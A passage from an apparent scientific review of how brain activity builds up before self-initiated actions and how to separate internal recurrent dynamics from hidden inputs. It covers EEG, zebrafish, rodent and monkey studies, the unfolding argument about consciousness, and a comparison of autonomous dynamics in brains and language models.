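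In other blocks, participants could skip only when a cross on the screen turned red. The computer based the timing of these instructions on each person's own earlier skips, so the two conditions matched closely. The 22 people in the analysis averaged 108 self-initiated skips, made after a mean of 7.3 seconds, and 106 instructed skips, made after a mean of 7.6 seconds.

Only the self-initiated skips had a readiness potential. The EEG also became more similar across trials before these skips than before the instructed ones, with the difference lasting from about 1.5 to 0.08 seconds before the press. Part of this convergence is an artefact, because the researchers set every recording to zero at the moment of the press, which removes all variability at that point. But they did this in both conditions, and an analysis with a different baseline gave consistent results. Variability before responses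 to the dots did not differ between the two kinds of block, so a general difference in attention or expectation is unlikely to explain the effect.

An accumulator also predicts some convergence, since every run ends at the threshold. To explain the difference between the conditions, Khalighinejad and colleagues let the size of the noise, c, change during a trial. They fitted this model to each person's average potential and found that c fell by 0.03 before self-initiated skips and rose by 0.02 before instructed ones. The fitted models then predicted how much variability would differ between the two conditions, and the predicted and actual differences had a correlation of 0.90 across people.

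The drop in noise is partly a product of the model. The model's imperative and leak parameters also differed between conditions, and an accumulator is an odd way to describe an action triggered by a red cross. Single trials provide more direct support, because the EEG became steadier before self-initiated skips and less steady before instructed ones. If something reliably reduces the noise before people act, then noise crossing a threshold does not fully explain the action. This is evidence of preparation, but it does not show when people became committed to skipping.

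### Neurons that time eye movements

A readiness potential averages over millions of cells and many trials, but zebrafish larvae are transparent enough for researchers to record individual neurons across the hindbrain. In *Ramp-to-threshold dynamics in a hindbrain population controls the timing of spontaneous saccades*, Ramirez and Aksay (2021) held 20 larvae in gel with their eyes free and recorded them in the dark. The fish still moved their eyes from side to side, pausing for a median of 11.4 seconds between movements. Most pauses lasted between 2 and 50 seconds.

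Ramirez and Aksay found 401 neurons whose activity rose before these movements, typically starting about five seconds ahead. A steeper rise meant a shorter wait, and activity reached a similar level each time the eyes moved. Because they had selected the neurons for rising before a movement, the rise itself is less informative than the fact that it predicted when individual movements would happen. Predicted and actual times correlated at 0.65, and still at 0.53 when the prediction used only the first two seconds of the rise. At best, the predictions were off by about 20 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for predictions based only on the time of the last movement and the usual distribution of pauses.

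A ballistic ramp would produce this result because its early slope determines when it ends. A noisy accumulator would also produce some correlation, because activity that is already high tends to cross the threshold sooner.

The researchers then destroyed neurons with a laser, which provides causal evidence that human EEG studies lack. Removing 7 to 25 cells lengthened the pauses by 54 per cent if the cells were rising neurons and by 28 per cent if they were not. In undamaged fish, the pauses shortened by 2 per cent. About half of the effect may therefore come from damage in general, but the rest suggests that the rising neurons help to set the timing. Larger lesions, each removing about 3 per cent of the hindbrain, lengthened the average pause from 11.9 to 17.9 seconds, while similar lesions in the spinal cord made little difference. The fraction of rising neurons that a large lesion destroyed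 correlated only weakly with its effect (0.19).

Darkness removed visual targets, but the hindbrain was still connected to the rest of the brain and the body. The experiment therefore shows that hindbrain neurons help time the movements, but not whether the signal that starts each ramp also comes from there.

### Asking people whether they were preparing

If the start of the readiness potential marked a conscious intention, people interrupted during the build-up should say they were about to move. Earlier studies seemed to find this, but Gavenas and colleagues suspected that in some trials the interruption came too late for people to stop. They designed their 2025 experiment to separate out those trials.

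Twenty-four students waited about three seconds, then pressed a key whenever they felt like it. On some trials, a tone sounded at a random time before they pressed, and they had to hold back the movement and say whether they had been preparing it. The researchers counted a press within 200 milliseconds of the tone as a failure to stop. On average, participants reported preparing on 26.9 per cent of the trials with a tone and not preparing on 40.4 per cent. They were unsure on 8.7 per cent and failed to stop on 24.1 per cent.

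The main EEG analysis included the 20 participants with a visible readiness potential. In the quarter of a second before the tone, the potential was about the same whether or not people then reported preparing. The Bayes factor was 0.091, so the data were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. But a clear potential preceded the failures to stop. When the researchers counted those failures as reports of preparing, the potential was larger before the "preparing" trials, much as in the earlier studies.

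This is good evidence against treating the early part of the potential as a sign of conscious preparation, but weaker evidence about what the potential is. Gavenas and colleagues simulated several models and found that a stochastic accumulator matched their results best, provided people base their answer on whether activity rises or falls just after the tone. But every model they tested matched the results if the answers were unrelated to the readiness potential. They also could not detect the difference after the tone that the accumulator model predicts, possibly because the brain's response to the tone hid it.

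Lower power at 12 to 20 Hz over the motor cortex, a common sign of motor preparation, did accompany reports of preparing. The difference was significant in the standard test (p = 0.004), but the Bayes factor of 0.711 was inconclusive. People may therefore base their answers on a signal other than the readiness potential.

The late-decision reading fits these results well. It can explain why the potential starts so early without assuming an unconscious decision, and why people can cancel a movement until about 200 milliseconds before it starts. Jeay-Bizot (2026), in *From intention to action*, concludes that neuroscientists have not yet found brain data showing a decision before the person is aware of it. The ballistic model is still possible, because it also matches the probing results if people's answers draw on something else.

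### Timing an action and authoring it

On both early and late accounts, activity inside the brain helps determine when a self-initiated movement happens. The zebrafish lesions support this most directly. But ramping activity is not specific to free actions. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, recorded 49 adults making free and forced choices and found no reliable difference between the two in the size of the build-up signals. In *Intrinsic timing, not temporal prediction, underlies ramping dynamics*, some cells' activity ramped up after each stimulus during passive behaviour, until the next stimulus reset it. *Ramping single unit activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum* links ramps to the start of waiting rather than to an upcoming impulsive action.

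The wiring behind a ramp also can't be inferred from the ramp alone. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* describes a model in which small recurrent modules form a feedforward chain. Each module's eigenvalue is below 1, so no module can produce the ramp by itself, but the feedforward connections between modules turn a steady input into a ramp.

It is also unclear where in the brain the build-up begins. In *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* (2017), Sakata, Itoh and colleagues scanned 20 men who squeezed a ball about twice a minute, either when they felt the urge or in response to a cue. Before the self-initiated squeezes, activity built up in a motor area long considered the origin of such movements. It also built up in the visual and auditory cortex, although the men were looking at an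 unchanging cross. The build-up began about ten seconds before the movement, allowing for the delay in blood flow. A researcher who recorded only the motor area would have to treat activity in all the other regions as outside input.

Some of the causes lie outside the brain. *The performance of mind* argues that participants in Libet's experiment had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, with only the exact moment still open. They had decided this because an experimenter asked them to. The accumulator's imperative represents this request, much as the rhythm network's state preserves the effect of a pulse that has ended. A movement that is self-initiated over the last two seconds is therefore partly a response to an instruction when the whole session is considered.

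To attribute an action to the person, we would need to know what the action depends on besides a threshold. Khalighinejad and colleagues chose the skip task because they think voluntary actions should respond to reasons, and their participants had a reason to skip. But the rewards stayed the same, so the experiment could not test whether a better reason for skipping would have changed the ramp or when people acted.

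## Separating input from internal dynamics in brain recordings

Recordings of brain activity leave out most of the signals that reach the recorded cells, so slow hidden input is a problem here too. Suppose a unit has no connection to itself and copies an unrecorded input whose successive values have a correlation of 0.9. A researcher who regresses the unit's next state on its current one will get a coefficient of 0.9, which wrongly suggests strong recurrence.

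A longer recording doesn't help. The unit's values k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9ᵏ, as do those of a unit that really does keep 0.9 of its activity at each step and receives only random noise. If the noise is normally distributed, recordings of the two units have identical statistics.

A more flexible model can still fail to distinguish a unit's own dynamics from those of its input. The unit with the apparent eigenvalue of 0.98 kept half of its own activity at each step, while its hidden input kept 95 per cent. A model fitted using the two previous steps can recover both numbers, 0.5 and 0.95, from a long recording of the unit alone. But the recording would have the same statistics if the unit kept 95 per cent and the input kept half, so the recording does not show which number belongs to the unit.

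*Signatures of hierarchical temporal processing in the mouse visual system* describes a similar effect in a model network in which each unit receives its own fluctuating input. When the recurrent connections were weak, a unit's activity was much more predictable if the input was correlated over about 30 milliseconds than if it was uncorrelated.

### Inferring the input from the activity

Some models try to solve this problem by inferring the missing input from the neural activity. Without further assumptions, this can make matters worse. Suppose the true system follows

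x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

and someone proposes a different matrix, A′, for the recurrent dynamics. The proposal fits perfectly if the inferred input contributes (A − A′) x(t) + B u(t), because adding A′ x(t) to this gives the true next state. If A′ is zero, the inferred input does all the work.

*Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) calls this error dynamical misattribution. Its example is a one-bit memory that receives brief pulses and stores the sign of the latest one. A rival model with no memory could produce the same activity if its inferred input switched with each pulse and then held its new value until the next.

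Researchers usually limit this freedom by assuming that inputs are weak or smooth, but their results then depend partly on that assumption. Versteeg and colleagues point out that nobody can check the accuracy of inferred inputs in most biological recordings. They therefore provide simulated recordings, with known inputs and dynamics, from networks trained on five tasks. In one task, the network moves a simulated arm, and its commands change the sensory signals it receives. The network's own dynamics are fairly simple, and the main difficulty is distinguishing them from the combined dynamics of network and arm.

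### Random clicks and the gaps between them

Luo and colleagues controlled the input, so they didn't have to infer it. Each of their 12 rats kept its nose in a central port while speakers on its left and right played clicks for 0.2 to 1 second. The rat then turned toward one side and received water if that side had played more clicks. The researchers recorded from six regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure connected to it. They recorded two or three regions in each rat, with an average of 318 neurons per probe in each session.

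The two speakers together played an average of 40 clicks per second at random times, so about two thirds of all 10-millisecond steps contained no click. The same brain state z therefore sometimes coincides with a click and sometimes with a gap, which lets researchers separate the autonomous dynamics, F(z, 0), from the input-driven dynamics, F(z, u) − F(z, 0). A continuous tone would have no gaps. If the clicks were evenly spaced, the brain's state might follow their rhythm, so that some states occurred only with a click and others only without one.

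Luo and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate F from the spikes and the click times. They found that two numbers were enough to describe the choice-related state. The result is a flow field, a map with an arrow at each state showing how fast and in what direction the state tends to change.

Early in a trial, the clicks moved the state much more than the autonomous dynamics did. Later, the autonomous dynamics dominated, and the state began moving in a largely perpendicular direction. This pattern was consistent across rats and sessions. The fitted model also predicted the recordings better than a version restricted to three existing theories of decision-making. In all three theories, autonomous dynamics play an important role throughout the decision.

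Luo and colleagues weighted the effect of a click by how often clicks occurred in each state, so a faster series of clicks would make the input look more dominant. This cannot easily explain the switch, however, because the average click rate stayed the same throughout each trial.

### When the rat makes up its mind

Luo and colleagues proposed that the switch marks the moment when the rat commits to a choice. To estimate this moment in single trials, they used a simpler model that keeps a running total of the evidence (right clicks minus left clicks), plus noise. When the total reaches an upper or lower bound, it stays there regardless of further clicks. At the same moment, the relation between the total and each neuron's firing changes.

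The inferred commitment time is when the probability of having reached a bound exceeds 0.8, given the clicks, the spikes and the rat's eventual choice. The researchers could identify this time in about 35 per cent of trials. It varied widely relative to the start of the clicks and the rat's movement, and could come a second or more before the movement.

If the rat has made up its mind by the inferred commitment time, later clicks should not affect its choice. Luo and colleagues tested this in the 9,397 of 55,057 trials in which the clicks played for at least 0.2 seconds both before and after that time. Clicks before the commitment time influenced the choice, but their influence dropped abruptly to zero afterwards. When they aligned the trials to the start of the clicks instead, the clicks' influence changed smoothly over time, with no abrupt drop.

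This is good evidence that the neural switch corresponds to a change in behaviour, but the test is not completely independent of the model, which assumes that clicks have no effect after the bound is reached. The estimated commitment times also depend partly on the clicks and the choice. Inferring these times from spikes alone would be a stricter test. The model also predicted that commitment would be detectable in more trials than it was. Other predictions fit the data better: the rats were less accurate in trials with no detectable commitment, and commitment was easier to detect when the evidence was stronger.

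It is less clear that the activity after commitment is self-originated. If an unrecorded region added up the clicks and sent the running total to the frontal cortex, the frontal cortex would appear to remember the total by itself. Luo and colleagues also suggest that a signal from the midbrain might trigger the change in how neurons represent the decision. The autonomous phase would then begin with an input from an unrecorded part of the brain.

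### Two explanations for the same prefrontal recordings

In the study by Soldado-Magraner and colleagues, monkeys watched moving coloured dots for 750 milliseconds and had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. A model whose recurrent dynamics changed between the tasks fitted the recordings about as well as one whose input weights changed. Allowing both to change did not improve the fit. A model in which only the starting state could change fitted the recordings much worse.

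The second explanation requires only a modest change in the input. In the monkey analysed in most detail, motion signals were about 38 per cent weaker when motion was irrelevant, and colour signals were about 22 per cent weaker when colour was irrelevant. Some studies have found attention effects of about this size in sensory areas, so the explanation is biologically plausible.

In both models, the inferred inputs were fairly simple, with three dimensions compared with 16 or 18 for the internal state. Keeping the inputs constant over time made the fit only slightly worse. This suggests that recurrent dynamics can account for much of the activity's complexity, although the fitting method favoured this result by penalising strong inputs.

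Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also fitted both models to the activity of an artificial recurrent network trained on the same task. Its builders had kept the input weights for motion and colour the same in both tasks, so the correct explanation was a change in the dynamics. Yet both models fitted equally well. The incorrect model needed a very large number of dimensions and extremely strong amplification, which might have been warning signs. Neither model had these warning signs when fitted to the monkey recordings.

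Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, brought random pulses to a similar task. Rats heard a series of sounds and had to judge either which side most of them came from or whether most were high or low. The researchers assumed that a sound's final effect on the decision is s · i, where i is the immediate push that the sound gives to the neural state. The vector s describes how the recurrent dynamics convert that push into progress toward a choice. The difference between the two tasks is then

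Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

where Δ is the difference between the tasks and a bar is the average over them. The first term comes from a change in the input and the second from a change in the recurrent dynamics.

Suppose the first coordinate of the state measures progress toward a choice. When a sound is relevant, it pushes the state by i = (0, 1), and s = (1, 1), so its final effect is s · i = 1. When the sound is irrelevant, the effect can fall to zero either because the push disappears, i = (0, 0), or because the dynamics change, s = (1, 0). In both cases, relevant and irrelevant sounds at first have the same effect on the first coordinate, and their effects differ only as the dynamics act on the push. An immediate difference would show that the input had changed along the choice direction, but a delayed one fits either explanation.

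Pagan and colleagues trained 20 rats and recorded from 7. The rats all performed well but differed considerably from one another, and the differences in their neural activity corresponded to differences in behaviour. Whether input or recurrence changes in a brain area may therefore depend on the animal, since different animals can combine the two in different proportions.

### Rotating activity in the motor cortex

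The same problem is central to a dispute about how the motor cortex produces movement. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2025) describes one side as the autonomous dynamical systems hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, preparation puts the motor cortex into a particular initial state, and activity during the movement then unfolds predictably from that state, without depending on sensory feedback.

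Much of the support came from recordings in which the activity of many neurons rotated during reaching. Researchers measure this by fitting

rate of change of x = M x

where x summarises the population's activity and M can only rotate it. In two dimensions, such an M makes x₁ change at a rate of −ωx₂ and x₂ at a rate of ωx₁, so the state moves in a circle at speed ω. If the equation fits well, present activity predicts how the activity will change. Many researchers concluded that connections within the motor cortex generate the pattern.

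This conclusion doesn't follow, because neurons can fit the equation without being connected to each other. For example, a swinging pendulum's position and velocity are out of step, so with suitable scaling, a plot of one against the other is a circle. Two neurons that merely copied these signals would fit the equation perfectly. An arm's joints also change velocity before they have moved very far, and sensory feedback carries information about both velocity and position to the brain.

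In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021), Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues tested this explanation with networks that controlled a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Signals about the joints and muscles reached the networks after a 50-millisecond delay. The networks learned to return the arm to its position after a push and to reach for targets. The researchers also trained networks without recurrent connections and analysed recordings from monkeys doing similar tasks. The table gives the share of the change in activity that rotation explained (R²).

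| Activity | Resisting a push | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Network without recurrent connections | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Simulated muscles | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Monkey motor cortex | 0.41 | not analysed |
| Monkey somatosensory and parietal cortex | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The networks without recurrent connections still had significantly more rotation than surrogate data with similar general properties. Their activity rotated more slowly, at 1.4 Hz instead of 2.1 Hz during reaching. When the task was to follow a target moving at constant speed, position and velocity no longer had the same relationship, and the rotation largely disappeared whether or not the network had recurrent connections. This supports the idea that the arm's movement shapes the rotation.

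Rotation is therefore poor evidence that an area generates its own activity. But Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out internal generation. Complex activity begins in the motor cortex 100 to 150 milliseconds before a movement, too early to be caused by feedback from that movement. It could come from the motor cortex itself or from other brain areas. The networks without recurrent connections were still part of a loop, because their output moved the arm and the arm's movement changed their input.

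The model in *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* can produce the same localised pattern of activity in two ways. If the recurrent connections are weak, the pattern depends on an external input specific to a direction of movement. If they are strong, the network sustains the pattern without such an input, and the starting state determines where the activity is concentrated.

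Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026), in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, favour external input as the source of motor cortical activity during reaching. They found a series of distinct changes in the activity of motor cortical neurons and reproduced them with hybrid neural networks. These networks consist of artificial neurons, some trained to match the firing of individual recorded neurons (*Hybrid Neural Network Models Explain Cortical Neuronal Activity During Volitional Movement*). In the 2026 networks, the changes resulted from neurons outside the motor cortex that became active in episodes, not from processing within it.

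Schwartz and colleagues conclude that continuous input is a plausible cause of the activity. Their networks support this by fitting the activity well with external input, but a model with stronger internal dynamics might also fit. To rule that out, they would need to record the actual inputs or change them in an experiment.

### Putting measured inputs into the model

As in the earlier example, recording the hidden input and adding it to the model solves the problem, and the copying unit's coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0. But the recording has to be accurate. If measurement error increases the variance of the recorded input by a tenth, the coefficient falls only to 0.31, because the unit's current state contains information about the input that the noisy recording lacks.

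*BRAID* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2025) presents a method for including measured inputs in nonlinear models of neural activity and behaviour. One recurrent network estimates the brain's current state from neural activity and inputs. Another then predicts several steps ahead using inputs but no new neural activity. These longer forecasts matter because new neural data already contain the effects of recent inputs, so a model that constantly receives new data can predict well without having learned the internal dynamics correctly.

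In simulations, BRAID recovered the eigenvalues of the internal dynamics more accurately than both DPAD, a nonlinear method that ignores inputs, and linear methods that include them. Vahidi and colleagues also applied BRAID to motor cortex recordings from a monkey reaching for targets, using the target's location as the measured input. The table gives the correlation between the fingertip's actual movement and the movement predicted 200 milliseconds ahead.

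| Method | 16-dimensional state | 64-dimensional state |
|---|---|---|
| BRAID | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Linear version of BRAID | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| DPAD, without inputs | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Including the target seems to help, although DPAD also differs from BRAID in that it is not trained on longer forecasts. DPAD came closer to BRAID when its state had more dimensions. This may be because a larger model can reproduce the dynamics of the missing input. If so, it predicts better by treating the input as part of the brain's internal dynamics.

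This application of BRAID does not resolve the dispute about the motor cortex. The model treated the fingertip's position and velocity as behaviour to predict, not as input, so its estimate of internal dynamics could include effects of feedback from the arm. This feedback is the input that Kalidindi and colleagues consider important.

Vahidi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure every input to a brain area. BRAID could be combined with a method that infers the unmeasured inputs, but inferred inputs contain no information beyond what is already in the recordings. Many different models may also fit the same data equally well.

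### Disturbing the activity and silencing its sources

An experimenter who can intervene does not need to know every input. The table compares the unit that copies a hidden input with one that keeps 0.9 of its own activity and receives uncorrelated noise.

| Test | Copying unit | Recurrent unit |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on its current state | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average effect of a push of size 1, one step later | 0 | 0.9 |
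| Average effect of the same push, three steps later | 0 | 0.73 |
| Activity left three steps after silencing the input | none | 73 per cent |

The effect of a single push may be hard to see because the hidden input keeps changing. But if the pushes come at random times, they have no systematic relation to the input, so the input's effects average out over many trials. Direct stimulation has an advantage over Luo and colleagues' clicks because it enters the brain at a known place, whereas the signal from a click passes through many other areas before it affects the frontal cortex.

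Soldado-Magraner and colleagues used simulations to find which disturbances would distinguish their two explanations. They pushed the activity at the start of a trial in each of the 20 directions in which it normally varied most. Several of these pushes grew strongly before fading in the model with changing recurrent dynamics, whereas they just faded in the model with changing inputs. Briefly removing the motion or colour signal produced only subtle differences between the models. The most informative experiment would therefore disturb the prefrontal cortex itself in many directions, which is harder than changing what a monkey sees.

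Natural variation between trials may sometimes substitute for stimulation. If activity happens to be higher than usual, researchers can observe how quickly the difference disappears. This requires recording the neurons simultaneously, but most neurons in the monkey data were recorded in different sessions. It also brings back the original problem, because a slow hidden input that varies between trials would make the difference last longer.

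Stimulation has a similar weakness if its effects travel to another area and come back. Suppose the copying unit also sends its activity to an unrecorded area, which returns 90 per cent of it a moment later. The effect of stimulating the unit will then last, even though the unit has no connection to itself. Whether this counts as self-sustained activity depends on whether the other area is part of the system.

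Silencing the other area would reveal such a loop, and it is also the most direct way to test whether activity depends on outside input. If activity continues normally after researchers silence an upstream area, that area cannot be supplying it from moment to moment. Kalidindi and colleagues cite an experiment showing that carrying out movements requires input from the motor thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. This counts against the idea that the motor cortex can produce movements entirely by itself once it is in the right initial state.

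If a pattern of activity disappears when the thalamus is silenced, that does not show that the thalamus supplies the pattern. For example, suppose a unit is on at the next step only if its own state (0 or 1) plus its input is at least 1.5. With a constant input of 1, the unit stays on if it is on and off if it is off, so it holds one bit of memory. The input is the same in both cases, so it contains no information about that bit. But if the input is silenced, the unit ends up off in both cases and the memory is lost. An experimenter could check for this in the brain by replacing the natural input with a constant one. If the pattern returned, the thalamus would only have been keeping the downstream area active enough to maintain it.

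## Recurrent and feedforward systems that behave alike, including language models

Stimulating or silencing part of a network requires access to its inside. An observer who can only supply inputs and watch outputs cannot tell whether a network has loops, because a feedforward network can produce the same behaviour. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, used this fact against theories that explain consciousness by how the parts of a system affect one another. Integrated information theory is one example. Another is recurrent processing theory, which holds that we see something consciously only when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. The argument has four premises:

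1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it bases on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems that turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures brain activity or something else inside them.
4. Brain activity cannot serve as an indicator of consciousness from the outset, because its relation to consciousness is what researchers want to discover.

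Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of consciousness that require recurrent loops are either false or untestable. Such a theory is false if a feedforward system that behaves like a recurrent one can also be conscious. If the theory's defenders insist that the feedforward system is unconscious, no experiment can support them, since both systems give the same reports. They imagine a surgeon replacing the brain's recurrent sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient would describe the sound of rain exactly as before.

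### Unrolling a loop

The self-connected tanh unit shows how the matching works. With a connection strength of 2 and a starting activity of zero, its first two steps are

x(1) = tanh(u(0))

x(2) = tanh(2x(1) + u(1))

Two units without a loop can do the same calculation. The first receives u(0) and passes its activity through a connection of strength 2 to the second, which also receives u(1). When u(0) is 1 and u(1) is 0, both versions give 0.76 followed by 0.91.

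Matching a hundred steps this way takes a hundred units. At step 101 the feedforward version has no units left, while the recurrent unit's activity is still near 0.96. A feedforward network can run indefinitely if it uses only recent inputs, but then older inputs no longer affect it. For a recurrent unit with a connection strength of 0.5, ignoring inputs more than ten steps old changes its activity by less than 0.001. But a pulse can affect the unit with a strength of 2 forever, so no fixed number of recent inputs is enough to reproduce its activity.

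Behavioural tests are still inconclusive despite this limit, because every experiment ends, and a longer one only rules out smaller feedforward networks. But behaviour can be evidence of loops if we also know the network's size. For example, suppose a network has ten units that each pass on their activity after one step. If it still responds to a pulse from a thousand steps ago, it must contain a loop. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that feedforward networks usually need many more neurons than recurrent ones, and suggest that brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull.

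*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) mentions another way to remove feedback, Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, which breaks a finite-state machine into a series of simpler machines that each affect only later ones. This works for any length of time, but the simpler machines can store their own states. Under the definition of a feedforward network used here, a part that keeps its state through a connection to itself still counts as a loop.

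A feedforward network can also be turned into a recurrent one that behaves the same way. Doerig and colleagues show how to insert a recurrent device with a very high Φ into a feedforward network and then cancel its effect on the output with further feedforward layers. A system can therefore contain loops that make no difference to what it does.

### Replies to the argument

In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue that the problem affects almost all current theories of consciousness. They treat unfolding as one example of a substitution, which replaces one physical system with another that produces the same reports but may change what the theory predicts about experience. Such substitutions are possible whenever the reports are independent of the data the theory uses to make predictions.

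In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) replies with a proof that no such substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories, which explain consciousness by what a system does. This agrees with Doerig and colleagues, who exempt functionalist theories from their argument. One of their examples is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes at once. Their feedforward version of the workspace keeps information available by copying it from each layer to the next.

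Defenders of integrated information theory accept that matching feedforward systems exist but maintain that they are unconscious. Doerig and colleagues consider this circular, because the only reason to believe these systems are unconscious is the theory itself. One can also reject the fourth premise by accepting brain measurements as evidence about consciousness, since these could then distinguish two systems with the same behaviour.

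The fourth premise does not apply to self-originated activity. Whether activity is self-originated depends on whether its causes lie inside the system, so measuring the system's internal workings is not circular. The unfolding argument therefore rules out tests for it based on behaviour alone, but not the stimulation and silencing experiments described earlier.

### Measuring the internal dynamics

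*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) responds to the unfolding argument by directly comparing the internal dynamics of brains and language models. It takes two main measurements from the linear model described earlier, x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise.

The first is the autonomous share, which is how much of the variance in the next state the current state explains beyond what the input explains:

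autonomous share = R²(next state | current state, input) − R²(next state | input)

The last term is the input share. In the study, a system is input-dominated if its input share is larger than its autonomous share, and autonomous-dominated otherwise. Like A₀, the autonomous share excludes anything the input could also explain, which is attributed to the input instead.

Suppose a unit keeps a fraction a of its activity at each step and adds a new, independent input. If there is no other noise, its autonomous share is a² and its input share is 1 − a². For a = 0.9, these are 0.81 and 0.19, so the unit counts as strongly autonomous-dominated even though its state is only a fading sum of past inputs.

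The second measurement is the size of the largest eigenvalue of A. Ordinary regression can misestimate it because recordings cover only some of the neurons. An input may affect an unrecorded neuron first and a recorded one later, which makes the input's effect look like internal dynamics. The study therefore uses subspace identification, which first infers the underlying state from past activity and inputs and then fits A and B to it. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) had introduced a version of this method for comparing neural systems.

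In tests on simulated systems with a true eigenvalue of 0.60 and inputs independent of the system's state, subspace identification estimated the eigenvalue at 0.600 to 0.601 regardless of input strength. In the same tests, the estimate from an ordinary regression rose from 0.601 to 0.671 as the input grew stronger. When the state strongly influenced the input, the estimated eigenvalue became unreliable and could exceed 1. The autonomous share was still usable when this influence was moderate, but it changes with input strength even when the recurrence stays the same.

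In further tests on nonlinear recurrent networks, the method recovered the expected eigenvalue to within 0.035 when it had access to every unit. It became unreliable when the data were reduced to the eight largest patterns of activity, as the study's brain recordings were, and all the units shared a simple input. The study therefore interprets only changes in the brain's eigenvalues, not their absolute size.

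### Brains compared with language models

The study reanalysed three sets of brain recordings:

- In the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in assessing value, 31 rats decided how long to wait for a reward.
- In the entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation, two monkeys moved mentally between landmarks.
- In the frontal cortex and striatum, 12 rats did the click task described earlier.

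It also analysed five language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters as they processed short statements of facts that take two steps to work out. The state was the activity in one layer over the last 12 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The input was a simplified description of the same tokens as they entered the model.

| System | Input share | Autonomous share |
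|---|---|---|
| Rat orbitofrontal cortex | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Monkey entorhinal cortex | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Rat frontal cortex and striatum | below 0.08 | about 0.27 |
| Five language models | 0.48–0.56 | 0.26–0.33 |

All three brain datasets count as autonomous-dominated and all five models as input-dominated. However, the models' autonomous shares are about the same as those of two of the brain datasets. The models are labeled differently from these two datasets because the input explains much more of the models' activity, as expected given that text is a language model's only input. For the orbitofrontal cortex, the input consisted of two variables based on the timing and value of the offered reward. It left out signals from the rest of the brain, and some of their effects would have counted as autonomous.

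The models' label also depends on how detailed the description of their input is. The original analysis described each token with eight numbers. When the study reduced this to two for two of the models, their input shares fell from 0.56 and 0.58 to 0.19 and 0.20, and their label changed to autonomous-dominated. Expanding the rats' input from two dimensions to eight raised the input share only from 0.086 to 0.138, so the orbitofrontal cortex kept its label.

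The contrast between the cortex and these two models remains when each side has eight dimensions. But the rats' eight dimensions were all functions of time and the offered reward, while the models' eight came directly from the text. The study notes that equal numbers of dimensions do not mean equal information, and it no longer describes the difference as categorical.

Comparisons within each system avoid some of these problems. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the autonomous share was slightly higher when rats had to infer that the rewards had changed than when conditions were well established. The median increase was 0.0089, and 24 of the 31 rats showed an increase. Four of the five language models showed no increase or a decrease when the text required an inference. In those four, the input share rose, which alone could have lowered the autonomous share. The fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed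 an average increase of 0.038 that had almost disappeared by the deepest layer tested.

The autonomous share in the orbitofrontal cortex did not vary with commitment. It did not differ reliably between trials in which rats waited for the reward and trials in which they gave up, or between long and short waits. These tests averaged over whole trials, so they could have missed a brief change at the moment of commitment.

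### Why a feedforward chain looks autonomous

The hundred-unit feedforward chain described earlier shows why a high autonomous share is not evidence of recurrence. With a new random input at every step, the chain has an autonomous share of 0.99 and an input share of 0.01. That would make it more autonomous-dominated than the rat orbitofrontal cortex.

The eigenvalue should in theory reveal the difference, because every eigenvalue of the chain is zero, but small errors in a fitted model can change the eigenvalues greatly. If the model of a ten-unit chain includes a false connection of strength 0.001 from the last unit to the first, all ten eigenvalues have a size of 0.001^(1/10), or about 0.5. For a hundred-unit chain, the same error gives 0.93.

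*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* reports this problem in its own tests. Its method correctly estimated an eigenvalue of 0.90 for a recurrent system, but gave a false value of about 0.5 for a feedforward chain. The chain's false value also changed more between the two halves of the simulation than the brain's eigenvalue did at commitment. According to the paper, the method cannot establish whether persistence in the cortex comes from loops or from a chain.

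For the same reason, the paper does not rely on the eigenvalues it calculated across a language model's layers, which form a feedforward chain. In the two models it examined layer by layer, the correct answer usually became the top prediction only in the later layers, if at all. The remaining layers process that answer further, but activity cannot circulate among them.

### Recurrent and feedforward networks on the same task

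Brains and language models differ in much more than whether they have loops, so the study also included artificial networks trained on a single task. Three types were recurrent: a simple recurrent network, and the GRU and LSTM, which have gates that control what they remember. The other three were feedforward and worked from a window of recent inputs: a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. There were six networks of each type, making 18 recurrent and 18 feedforward networks.

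The networks learned the same kind of click task as the rats. In one version, the clicks continued until the end, and in the other, there was a silent delay before the response. The networks' accuracy ranged from 94.3 to 94.9 per cent in the first version and from 92.6 to 93.2 per cent in the second. A network counted as committed once its confidence in one side passed 90 per cent, provided it favoured that side until the end.

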